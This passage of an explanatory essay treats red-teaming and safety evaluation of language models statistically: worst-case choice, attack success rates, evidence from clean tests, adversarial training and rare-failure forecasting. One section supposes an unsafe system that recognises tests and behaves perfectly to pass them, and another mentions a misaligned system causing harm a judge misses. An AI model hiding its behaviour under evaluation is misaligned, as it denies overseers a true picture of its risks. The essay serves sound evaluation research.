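He also mentions a suggestion that people are generally too optimistic about their plans, which again calls for correcting the estimates. One reader who later reviewed the post complained that it didn't bring out deep differences between the arguments. One such difference is how they relate to probability. When something optimises against a plan, the worst case becomes likely because it is the worst. The arguments from bad outcomes, small routes and optimism imply that failure is more likely than people think. The remaining two are about which problems to work on.

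### Impossible guarantees and attainable regret

Several replies under the post questioned whether worst-case assumptions are useful in machine learning. One commenter, who had written a doctoral thesis on such assumptions, expected most of them to make the problem impossible to solve. He pointed to the "no free lunch" theorems, which show, roughly, that if the data could continue in any way, no learning method predicts new cases better than any other on average. He preferred to assume the worst about one part of the problem and make statistical assumptions about the rest. He had once built such a method, but it was too brittle in practice because its statistical assumptions were unreasonable.

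He also doubted in 2021 that anyone could make language models fully robust to attack with the methods then available, though he thought researchers would learn a lot by trying. Maximin always ranks some option best, but that option's worst payoff may still be unacceptable.

Another commenter answered that good predictions in the worst case are impossible, but low regret in the worst case is a sensible aim. Suppose a program must predict a long series of yes-or-no answers, and an opponent chooses each answer by tossing a fair coin. No program can expect to get more than half right. But always predicting yes or always predicting no would hardly do better, so the program's regret against the better of the two is small.

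A standard result in online learning, the study of prediction one case at a time, makes this precise. A program that chooses at random among $N$ fixed options, with more weight on those that have done well so far, can keep its expected regret over $T$ rounds to at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,T\ln N},$$

whatever sequence of conditions the opponent has prepared. With two filters and 10,000 attacks, the program would let through at most about 59 more attacks on average than the better single filter would have. This requires the organisation to learn after each attack what both filters would have done. And if both filters were useless against the attacks, the program would be useless too, with almost no regret.

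### A lottery over language models

Zero-sum games can also help choose a language model. On leaderboards such as LMArena, users see two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. The leaderboards usually turn these votes into one strength score per model. A single ranking based on these scores can't represent a cycle in users' preferences, such as preferring model A to B, B to C, and C to A.

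A *maximal lottery* replaces the ranking with probabilities for choosing each model. It treats the votes as a zero-sum game in which each player picks a model and the payoff is the margin of victory. On average, the lottery wins at least half of its comparisons against any other model or mixture of models. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a maximal lottery can still serve some users badly.

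In their example, model 1 beats model 2 and model 2 beats model 3, each in 80% of comparisons, among both English and Spanish speakers. English speakers also prefer model 1 to model 3 by the same margin, but Spanish speakers prefer model 3. If 51% of the votes are English, the maximal lottery always picks model 1, which wins only 20% of comparisons with model 3 among Spanish speakers. If the English share falls to 49%, the lottery picks models 1 and 3 with nearly equal probability.

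Their *robust lottery* guards against changes in the mix of users. Let $P_k(p,j)$ be the share of comparisons that lottery $p$ wins against model $j$ in group $k$, and let $w_k$ be that group's share of the users. The robust lottery attains

$$\max_p\ \min_{w \in W}\ \min_j\ \sum_k w_k\, P_k(p,j),$$

where $W$ contains every mix of groups within a chosen total-variation distance of the observed one. A radius of 0 gives the ordinary maximal lottery, and a radius of 1 protects whichever group does worst. The guarantee can never exceed 50%, because the rival could be the same lottery.

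With a radius of 1, the solution to the example is to pick model 1 two thirds of the time and model 2 one third. This mix wins at least 40% of comparisons in either language against any model, twice what model 1 alone guarantees. The mix includes model 2, even though both groups prefer model 1 to it, because model 2 beats model 3.

Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on votes that LMArena collected between April and July 2025. They grouped 37,109 votes on 23 models by the language of the question: 26,172 English, 4,842 Polish, 3,530 Russian and 2,565 Chinese. They also grouped about 23,000 votes by the voter's ethnicity, using HUMAINE, a collection of votes with information about the voters. In each case they computed the lotteries from 80% of the votes and tested them on the rest.

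The ordinary maximal lottery on LMArena always chose Gemini 2.5 Pro. In an earlier version of the paper, Khalaf and colleagues gave the weights of the robust lottery:

| Model | Maximal lottery | Robust lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 29.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (experimental) | 0% | 27.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0% | 6.7% |

On held-out votes, a larger radius raised the win rate of the worst-served groups and modestly lowered that of the best-served. The gap in win rate between the votes used to build the lottery and the held-out votes shrank from about 6 percentage points to about 2. These models are now old, so the result matters more for the method than for the weights.

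There is little evidence about particular pairs of models. Twenty-three models make 253 pairs, so each pair has only about ten Chinese-language votes on average. The pair on which the language groups disagreed most, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4, had 54 English votes but only 17 Polish, 10 Russian and 5 Chinese. The paper's formal bound on regret covers errors in estimating each group's share of users and takes the preferences within each group as known. For LMArena, that bound gives a radius of only about 0.025, so anyone choosing a larger radius has to judge how much the mix of users might change.

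The method does resist one kind of manipulation. Khalaf and colleagues prove that adding copies of a model that are no better than the original leaves the other models' weights unchanged, so a developer can't gain by submitting near-duplicates to the leaderboard. Under minimax regret, a supplier in the running example could change the choice by entering option D.

But the case for protecting the worst-served group has to rest on fairness or on uncertainty about future users, because nobody is choosing the users' languages to make the lottery do badly. The guarantee is also an average over draws, so a Polish speaker may still get a model that Polish speakers dislike. An organisation that can detect a message's language could run a separate lottery for each language. In the three-model example, that would raise the guarantee from 40% to 50% for both groups.

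## Red-teaming as a search for the worst case

The worst case for a robust lottery can be calculated because there are only a few groups of voters to check. Nobody can check every message the public might send to an AI system, so developers use red-teaming to search for bad cases. Maximin requires the system's lowest possible score, and the lowest score found by red-teaming is either equal to that or higher.

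Let $S$ be the state set and $T$ the conditions that a red team has tried. Every condition in $T$ is also in $S$, so

$$\min_{s\in T} w(a,s)\ \ge\ \min_{s\in S} w(a,s).$$

The lowest payoff the team has found is therefore an upper limit on the option's security level. The true worst case is at least that bad and may be far worse. Further searching can only lower this limit or leave it unchanged.

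The running table gives C, the powerful system, a payoff of −10 under attack, but that column combines many different attacks. Suppose testers find a message that makes C reveal a customer's records, with a payoff of −40. C's security level is then −40 or lower. If K, the present process, guarantees 30, maximin will prefer K to C whatever anyone learns about C afterwards. If the testers had found no payoff below 35, they still couldn't have shown that maximin prefers C, because a message they hadn't tried might have a payoff below 30.

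Even a finding against C depends on two judgments. The failure has to be as bad as the testers claim, and the condition under which it occurs has to be on the organisation's list. A failure that requires a staff password doesn't count if the organisation has left dishonest employees off the list, though it may be a good reason to revise the list.

A report on one system is not enough to apply minimax regret, because regret depends on how the alternatives would have done. If C's payoff on a forged claim is −40 and staff would have had a payoff of 30, C's largest regret is at least 70, but if staff and B, the cautious system, would also have had −40, C's regret on that claim is zero. To tell which is true, the testers would have to send the same claim to all three, which a team hired to examine one product has no reason to do.

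### How far proofs reach

A lower bound on a system's worst-case payoff requires a proof that covers every condition in the set. If someone proves that B's payoff never falls below 5, and a red team has found a payoff of −40 for C, then B has the better worst case, even if the red team's search was incomplete.

Researchers have written programs that attempt such proofs for neural networks. Given a network, a set of inputs and a property, the program either proves that the property holds for every input in the set, produces an input that violates it, or runs out of time. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared 13 of these programs. The winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

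These are good results on small networks and narrow sets of inputs. The largest network had 138 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The vision transformers, which share their basic design with today's language models, had about 70,000. Their set of inputs was one small photograph and every version of it in which each colour value changes by at most 1/255. The classifiers in a text benchmark had about 4,000 parameters and read each sentence as a list of 30 numbers. The benchmark's proofs cover a box around the numbers for a sentence and some generated rewordings of it, but other rewordings may fall outside the box.

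The programs can also be wrong. The winner had one result that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the fourth-place program had 94.

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, obtained guarantees for language models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters by asking a narrower question, namely how likely a model's response to a single prompt is to pass a fixed check, such as a toxicity filter. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Their program explores the possible responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and adds up the probability of the finished responses that pass and of those that fail. The remaining probability belongs to unfinished responses, which could still pass or fail. If responses with 70% of the probability pass and 5% fail, the chance of a passing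 response is between 70% and 95%.

The toxicity check covered 300 prompts. For one model with 30 billion parameters, the program proved that the chance of a passing response was at least 90% on 74 prompts and below 90% on 93, but it could not decide the other 133. A method that drew responses at random, using the same amount of computation, left 232 undecided. Checking a prompt took about two minutes with responses limited to 32 tokens, and longer responses require more computation.

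These bounds account for the model's randomness but not for the choice of prompt. An attacker would look for a prompt nobody has checked, and a 90% chance of passing is far weaker than a guarantee that the model never fails.

Another approach is to put a guard on the model's output without proving anything about the model itself. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows that if the generator can produce any output, then for some policies no program can perfectly separate permitted outputs from forbidden ones. In those cases, any guard that stops every forbidden output must also stop infinitely many permitted ones. Stopping every forbidden output isn't enough to make a guard useful, since a guard that blocks everything does that too. The theorem doesn't rule out guarantees about particular properties, or about systems whose outputs have a maximum length.

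Ordinary software can sometimes provide the limit instead. Suppose the payments program refuses any refund above $50 and allows three a day per account. Fraudulent refunds then cost at most $150 per account per day, whatever C writes, and proving this requires analyzing a few lines of code rather than C. The $50 cap lowers the payoff in ordinary use, because some honest customers are owed more.

### Light testing makes a system look good

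Since few systems come with a proof, buyers may be tempted to compare the worst failures that red teams have found. This rewards the system that somebody tested least. Suppose each independent probe has a probability $p$ of exposing a particular flaw. The chance that $n$ probes expose it is

$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

With $p=0.02$, 20 probes find the flaw 33% of the time and 200 probes find it 98% of the time.

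A buyer who ranks suppliers by the worst failure they report gives them a reason to stop looking for failures. Suppose two suppliers sell systems with this same flaw, and one runs 20 probes while the other runs 200. There is a 66% chance that only the more thorough supplier finds the flaw, and a 0.6% chance that only the other does. Even if the more thorough supplier's system failed half as often, with $p=0.01$, 200 probes would still have an 87% chance of exposing its flaw.

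The same applies to comparisons with the present process. An organisation that spends a month attacking C and never tries to trick its own staff will find more failures in C than in their work, partly because it looked for them there.

A fair comparison requires equal testing effort. With the same number of independent probes of the same kind, the system with the smaller $p$ is less likely to show the flaw, so the ranking is some evidence of which system has the smaller $p$. If the logs are detailed enough, a buyer can partly correct for unequal effort. For example, if 4 of 200 independent probes succeeded against one system, a random 20 of them would include at least one success about 35% of the time, and the buyer can compare that figure with the result of a 20-probe test of another system.

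An equal number of probes doesn't guarantee equal effort. If testers spend a week developing 200 messages against C and then send the same messages to B, B has an advantage, because nobody looked for B's weaknesses. In a better test, similar testers have the same time, tools and access for each system, and they develop their probes from scratch for each one.

### When attack success rates are comparable

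Many red teams report an *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that succeed, instead of the single worst result. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that comparisons between such rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from them. They say a comparison is valid only if the quantities that the rates estimate are comparable and the rates measure those quantities accurately.

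Their main example is an earlier study that credited its own way of attacking a model with an 89% success rate, against 31% for a rival. The 31% counted one response per harmful request. The 89% came from producing 392 responses per request and picking the one that looked most harmful. If each response has only a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one among 392 is

$$1-0.99^{392}\approx 98\% .$$

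The two figures therefore measure different things, much like a two-year survival rate for one drug and a three-year rate for another. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the study's experiment, single responses succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly all the settings they tried. They also made 160 plain requests 50 times each, and 83% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. Another study reported an 88% success rate on the same model for the best of 17 specially designed attacks, though it used a different judge.

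A *judge* is the person or program that decides whether an attack worked, and its mistakes can make equally safe systems look different. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, and the judge flags a share $t$ of real successes and a share $f$ of harmless responses, the expected measured rate is

$$t\alpha+f(1-\alpha).$$

Suppose attacks on each of two systems succeed half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. The judge flags 90% of the first system's harmful responses and 30% of its harmless ones, so the measured attack success rate is 60%. It flags 76% of the second system's harmful responses and 16% of its harmless ones, so the measured rate is 46%. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and each kind of attack.

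Test requests may not measure what they are meant to, in which case a high attack success rate is weak evidence about safety. One test set counted a request for tips on using adult dating apps as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break the developer's policy for only one of the set's ten requests about political activities.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and ran eight judges on identical responses. Many of the papers took their success criteria from earlier datasets or tools without stating what the criteria were. The choice of judge and cutoff changed the success rates and, in one comparison, reversed which model appeared more robust. The experiment covered only two models, two attacks and one set of English requests, so it shows that such reversals can happen but not how common they are.

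### What a clean result is worth

If a test finds no failures, the lowest payoff found doesn't help determine the worst case, but the result may still be evidence about how often the system fails. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (July 2026), Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs, a security firm's research arm, calculates how much evidence it provides. The methods are mostly elementary statistics, as Kaur acknowledges.

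AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a system's true harm rate were $p$, the chance of no harmful response in 520 independent prompts would be $(1-p)^{520}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is 0.57%. If a test finds no harmful responses, then with 95% confidence the system's harm rate on such prompts is at most 0.57%, or about 1 in 174.

To turn this into evidence for or against release, Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the system has an elevated harm rate $p_u$ or an acceptable rate $p_s$. A clean result on $n$ prompts multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by

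$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n}.$$

If the two harm rates are 1% and 0.5%, $\Lambda$ is about 0.073 for 520 prompts, so passing all of them lowers even odds on the higher rate to about 1 to 14. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, $\Lambda$ is 0.77 and passing barely changes the odds, because a system with a harm rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time.

A single failure can even count in a system's favour. In 520 prompts, the unsafe system, with a 1% failure rate, should produce about five harmful responses, and the acceptable system, with a 0.5% rate, between two and three. The acceptable system is about seven times as likely to produce exactly one. A maximin chooser would count the same result against the system, because one harmful response is enough to lower the worst payoff. Both readings are correct, since Kaur's hypotheses concern how often harm occurs and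 maximin concerns whether it can occur.

Like any test score, the 0.57% bound holds only for requests that resemble the test prompts. If none of the 520 prompts is in Polish, a clean result gives no upper bound on the failure rate in an office where customers write in Polish.

Kaur compared the prompts in two benchmarks to 9,089 real requests that ordinary users sent to chatbots. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. The benchmark prompts may be much closer to what attackers send, as their designers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

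The 520 prompts may also not be fully independent. If they come in families of 25 similar prompts, and responses within a family have a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction divides the sample size by 3.4, so the prompts provide roughly as much information as 150 independent ones.

The unit that testers count also matters. Kaur cites the document Anthropic published with its Claude 2 model, which reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. The testers had drawn five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the document doesn't give the number of harmful responses. A reader therefore can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which matters to users because they receive individual responses.

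### Searches that tell safe from unsafe

A skilled search can be far more informative than a fixed list of prompts. Let $q_1$ be the chance that the search succeeds against an unsafe system, and $q_0$ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. An acceptable system can still yield a "success" because it has minor flaws or because the judge makes a mistake. A search that comes back empty multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by

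$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

Kaur's illustrative figures show why a high success rate isn't enough.

| Search | Success on unsafe systems | Success on acceptable systems | Chance of unsafe after an empty search, from 50% | Chance of unsafe after a success, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminating | 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Undiscriminating | 90% | 85% | 40% | 51% |

Both searches break nine in ten unsafe systems, so publishing only that figure would make them look equally good. The undiscriminating search also breaks nearly every other system, so its result is weak evidence about the system tested. Five undiscriminating searches that find nothing give less evidence than one discriminating search that finds nothing. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to match that one discriminating search, if the harm rates being compared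 were 0.1% and 0.05%.

The comparison depends on counting searches correctly. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the reply to the one before, has run one search. Repeating it means having a different expert start again without the first expert's notes. Counting the hundred messages as independent trials would greatly overstate the evidence.

To estimate $q_1$, testers need a *positive control*, a system they know has the flaw. The organisation could plant a weakness in a copy of C, give the copy to several teams without telling them what it is, and count how many find the weakness. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such reference systems but almost never publish how often the search succeeded.

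A few runs give only a rough estimate of $q_1$. If nine teams out of ten find the planted weakness, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. With $q_0$ at 10%, a search that finds nothing cuts the odds to a ninth if $q_1$ is 90%, but only to about half if $q_1$ is 56%. The planted weakness may also be easier to find than a natural one. $q_0$ is even harder to estimate, because doing so requires a system that everyone agrees is acceptable. However, an upper limit on $q_0$ gives a cautious estimate of the search's value.

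A planted flaw can overstate how well a search works if the system recognises tests. Suppose the search found the planted flaw 90% of the time, but an unsafe system has a 50% chance of being the kind that always recognises a test and then behaves perfectly. The search would then succeed on only 45% of unsafe systems, and finding nothing would multiply the odds that the system is unsafe by 0.61 instead of 0.11.

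Repeating the search doesn't help, because a system that recognises one test will recognise the next. After seven empty searches, the odds that the system is unsafe are slightly higher than at the start, because an acceptable system would have set off a false alarm by then about half the time, while a system that hides its behaviour never does. Kaur makes the related general point that if a system adopts a single strategy once it detects a test, that strategy limits how much all the results together can reveal.

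### A threshold for release

Kaur also derives how strong the evidence must be before release. Let $L$ be the *loss ratio*, the cost of releasing an unsafe system divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Let $O_0$ be the *prior odds*, the probability that the system is unsafe divided by the probability that it is acceptable, before the test. After a result with likelihood ratio $\Lambda$, the odds are $O_0\Lambda$. Release has the lower expected cost when $L\,O_0\Lambda \le 1$, so the result must satisfy

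$$\Lambda \le \frac{1}{L\,O_0}.$$

With a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds, the threshold is 0.01. For harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on 915 prompts reaches it. If both rates were a tenth as high, the test would need 9,204 prompts.

In the running example, suppose an unsafe C has a payoff of −1,000, an acceptable C has a payoff of 100, and K has a payoff of 30. A wrong release loses 1,030 points and a needless delay loses 70, so the loss ratio is about 14.7. At even odds and the same harm rates, 534 clean prompts would be enough. If an unsafe C had a payoff of only −10, the loss ratio would be below 1, and the organisation should release C at even odds without testing.

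This threshold depends on the prior odds, which an organisation facing ambiguity doesn't have. Suppose it knows only that the odds lie between 0.1 and 10. It would need 458 clean prompts if they were 0.1 and about 1,372 if they were 10. If it wants release to be at least as good as delay under every prior in the range, it must use the least favourable value, 10, and run the larger number. Uncertainty about the loss ratio has the same effect, because only the product of the prior odds and the loss ratio matters.

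This caution requires only a little more testing here, since each tenfold rise in the prior odds adds about 457 prompts. But if the odds had no upper limit, no number of clean prompts would be enough. As with plain maximin and trials, the organisation needs some upper bound on the chance that the system is unsafe before testing can affect its decision.

The answer also depends on which harm rate counts as acceptable. If the acceptable rate were 0.1% instead of 0.5%, 509 clean prompts would be enough, instead of 915, because a clean result would better distinguish the two hypotheses. The calculation also treats a 1% harm rate as disastrous and a 0.5% rate as acceptable, whereas real losses would rise gradually with the rate.

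### Making failures harder to find

Developers can improve a system through *adversarial training*, which means adding the failures a red team finds to the training data, training again and repeating the search. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. Redwood's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* describes the original aim as a system that, as far as the team could tell, never produced a certain kind of failure.

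In a deliberately simple task, one language model added a sentence to a short story extract, and a second model, the classifier, was meant to block any sentence that introduced an injury to a character. A failure was an injurious sentence that the classifier let through. Contractors wrote such sentences by hand, a language model paraphrased them, and other contractors used a tool that highlighted the most important words and suggested replacements. Ziegler and colleagues retrained the classifier on the results after each round.

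| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary test stories | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The ordinary test showed no clear difference between the two classifiers, but people needed about twice as long to find a failure in the later one. Some failures remained after the training, though they tended to be less blatant.

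To compare the classifiers, each contractor worked on a randomly assigned version each day, without knowing which one, so that every version received about equal effort. Requiring the same number of attempts on each version could have biased the result, because some contractors might have been better at attacking one version than another.

Minutes per failure is a useful measure if attackers give up when an attack takes too long. The extra 24 minutes would matter to a fraudster who had to find a new weakness for every claim, but much less to one who could use the same weakness a thousand times, or sell it to others, before anyone fixed it.

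A longer search time also applies only to the kinds of search people have tried. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, had already warned that developers who test against a weak attack may end up with a model that still has weaknesses that the attack doesn't find. With stronger attacks, they cut the accuracy of several recently proposed defences to nearly zero.

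Work on language models since 2022 has run into the same problem. Kaur cites published attacks in which models refused a request in its usual wording but complied when it was reworded. Success rates on familiar and unfamiliar attacks also diverge once models do well on the standard tests. Unlike a fixed list of attacks that developers have already trained against, an adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence.

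Training on the conditions in $T$ raises the lowest payoff within $T$ but may not improve payoffs in the rest of $S$. The red team's figure is still a correct upper limit on the worst-case payoff, but the gap between the two may have grown. Kaur recommends reporting the usual score alongside results on attacks that the developer hasn't seen. An organisation that buys C could go further by hiring new testers after each round of fixes and letting them try anything an outsider could do.

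### Is red-teaming too unreliable or too narrow?

The most basic complaint is that testers will never find everything. Suppose each new flaw takes twice as long to find as the one before. A team that doubles its testing time would find one more flaw. A million users who each spent as much time as the team would together find about 20 more, provided they didn't duplicate one another's work. On these assumptions, even an excellent red team leaves many failures for the public to discover.

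This is a strong objection to treating an empty search as proof of safety. The failures that the team did find still matter, and some may be enough to reject a system or remove its access to the accounts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this use of red-teaming as a kind of existence proof, which can reveal problems that nobody had thought to look for. Their criticism of success rates doesn't apply to it, because it doesn't compare rates. If a tester shows that one message opens every customer's file, that is important for the organisation to know, even if nobody can say what share of messages would do the same.

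Other critics consider safety benchmark results too unreliable to guide decisions, and they often have a good case when the results are used to compare systems. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 prompts for each system. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23%. But she thinks it goes too far to conclude that safety benchmarks are worthless. Setting an upper limit on one system's harm rate is easier than ranking two systems. If a system passes only by giving no harmful responses to 299 prompts, one with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of passing.

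Her defence is weaker for rare disasters. If an unsafe system causes harm on fewer than about 1 in 70,000 prompts, and an acceptable system does so half as often, then even a test of 100,000 prompts that finds no harm can't halve the odds that a system is unsafe. For such harms, Kaur recommends relying on other evidence instead of larger benchmarks. She assumes her harm rates because developers have published few measurements, so her figures show what a test of a given size could establish, not how safe any current system is.

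Red-teaming can also reward too narrow a range of behaviour, since a system that refuses every request will pass most red-team tests. Chouldechova and colleagues note that most studies of this kind treat refusal as safety, and that other researchers increasingly question this. An organisation that chose between B and C only by their red-team results would, like maximin, ignore how well each system performs outside its worst case.

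Testers can avoid this by measuring usefulness in the same study. Ziegler and colleagues set their classifier so strictly that it rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. When people compared the filtered stories with unfiltered ones, the filtered versions won 49.4% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. The strict filter barely reduced quality because the story generator could try another sentence when one was rejected. An honest refund claim can't be replaced with another, so a filter that wrongly rejected a quarter of such claims would deny those customers refunds they were owed.

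## Estimating rare failures instead of assuming the worst

A red team can establish that a failure is possible, but an organisation may want to know how often it will happen before giving up a useful system because of it. The main alternative to choosing by the worst case is to estimate how often rare failures will happen and how much harm they will do, then weigh that harm against the system's benefits.

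Suppose the organisation in the running example handles ten million requests a day. C, the powerful AI system, saves $2 per request compared with staff, and a serious failure, such as releasing someone's records, costs $500,000. C is then worth using if it fails seriously on fewer than 1 request in 250,000. At one failure in a million requests, failures cost an average of 50 cents per request, so C is still worth using. Under maximin, it would make no difference whether the failure rate was one in a million or one in ten.

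Ordinary tests are too small to measure such frequencies. A failure with a probability of one in a million per query has a 90% chance of never appearing in a test of 100,000 queries, since

$$(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000}\approx 0.90 .$$

At ten million queries a day, the same failure happens about ten times a day. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent once the model is in use. A test with no failures still gives an upper limit on the failure rate, as in the last section, but with 100,000 queries that limit is about 1 in 33,000, which is too high to justify choosing C.

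### Forecasting from near misses

A test usually records only whether each response was harmful. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from the same queries by measuring each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Language models pick their words partly at random, so a query that nearly always gets a refusal may get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. Queries like this are evidence about the worse queries that a larger sample would contain.

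The forecast has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability $p$ of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, which spreads out the very small probabilities and rises with $p$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds, and convert it back to a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of $n$ queries.

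The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, the largest value approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is a straight line on this scale.

If the elicitation probability of the one-in-$n$ query is written as $10^{-k}$, the line implies that each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $k$ by the same fraction. Suppose the probability is $10^{-6}$ for the one-in-100 query and $10^{-4}$ for the one-in-1,000 query, so the fraction is two thirds. The forecast is then $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 queries and $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7%, for the worst of 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries can therefore produce no harmful responses and still lead to a forecast that someone will send a query that elicits one about 1 time in 60.

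Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or of a key word in it. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results from much larger sets. They also tried a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

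| Quantity forecast | Average error, line through the top ten | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in orders of magnitude, so an average error of 1.7 means the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50. For the worst query, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. But many of the probabilities were tiny, and the average error was below 2 percentage points. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the bell curve's 72%.

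The last row of the table matters because small risks add up. If 10,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one harmful response is 63%.

In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses and counted those that contained the key word. The average error for the worst query was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. They also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, with similarly small errors. However, those answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work. All the models they tested are now old.

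The forecasts reached at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the test, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would require running a billion queries. Jones and colleagues expect longer forecasts to work, since a billion queries are only a little further along the line, but this assumption is untested. A forecast from 1,000 test queries would have to reach four orders of magnitude beyond the test to cover one day of the organisation's traffic, and more than six to cover a year.

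### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Measuring small elicitation probabilities by brute force is expensive. If a query's probability is 1 in 10,000, there is a 95% chance that 500 responses include nothing harmful. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe copy, draw responses from the copy, and correct for the alteration. With $k$ responses $x_1,\dots,x_k$, the estimate is

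$$\hat p=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{copy}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $h(x_i)$ is 1 if a judge finds the response harmful and 0 otherwise. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful response, that response counts as a thousandth of a failure.

The copy has to be unsafe enough to fail often, but close enough to the original that a few heavily weighted responses don't dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models, or let the copy write the opening words and the original write the rest. With 10 to 20 times fewer responses, their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

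They also found that testing only one response per request can make two models look equally safe when they are not. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful response to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once. After 10,000 responses per request, Llama had given at least one harmful response to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

The wording of a request matters just as much. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each of 309 requests 25 times, without trying to make the requests more effective at eliciting harmful responses. The probability of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst paraphrase.

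One query's risk is therefore a poor guide to the next query's, but the spread of risks across many queries can still be informative. If queries arrive independently from one distribution, the chance that the worst of $n$ has an elicitation probability above $\tau$ is

$$1-\Pr(\text{elicitation probability}\le\tau)^n .$$

If 1 query in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, a batch of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one. Angell and colleagues estimated the spread from 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases and accurately predicted the worst cases in the other 70%.

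This was a fairly easy test, because the second set was only about twice as large as the first. Nearly every request also had versions in both sets, unless the random split kept all the paraphrases of a request together. To forecast beyond the test, the developer needs something like Jones and colleagues' line, because the formula alone gives an estimated chance of zero for any $n$ if no tested query exceeds the threshold.

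The method also requires access to the model's weights, which a customer buying C as an online service won't have. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes and that a capable misaligned system could cause harm the judge doesn't detect.

No estimate of this kind is exact, so it matters whether it is too high or too low. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared methods for estimating probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion on small models. Their own method estimates the probability of a rare event through a chain of less rare ones, much as six steps with a 1-in-10 chance each give a one-in-a-million chance. It usually did best when overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally. When underestimates were penalised much more, an older method that tended to overestimate could do better. Underestimates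 are also much worse for the organisation, since needlessly rejecting C costs $2 per request, while using C would cost $50 per request if its failure rate were 1 in 10,000.

### Training a model to fail predictably

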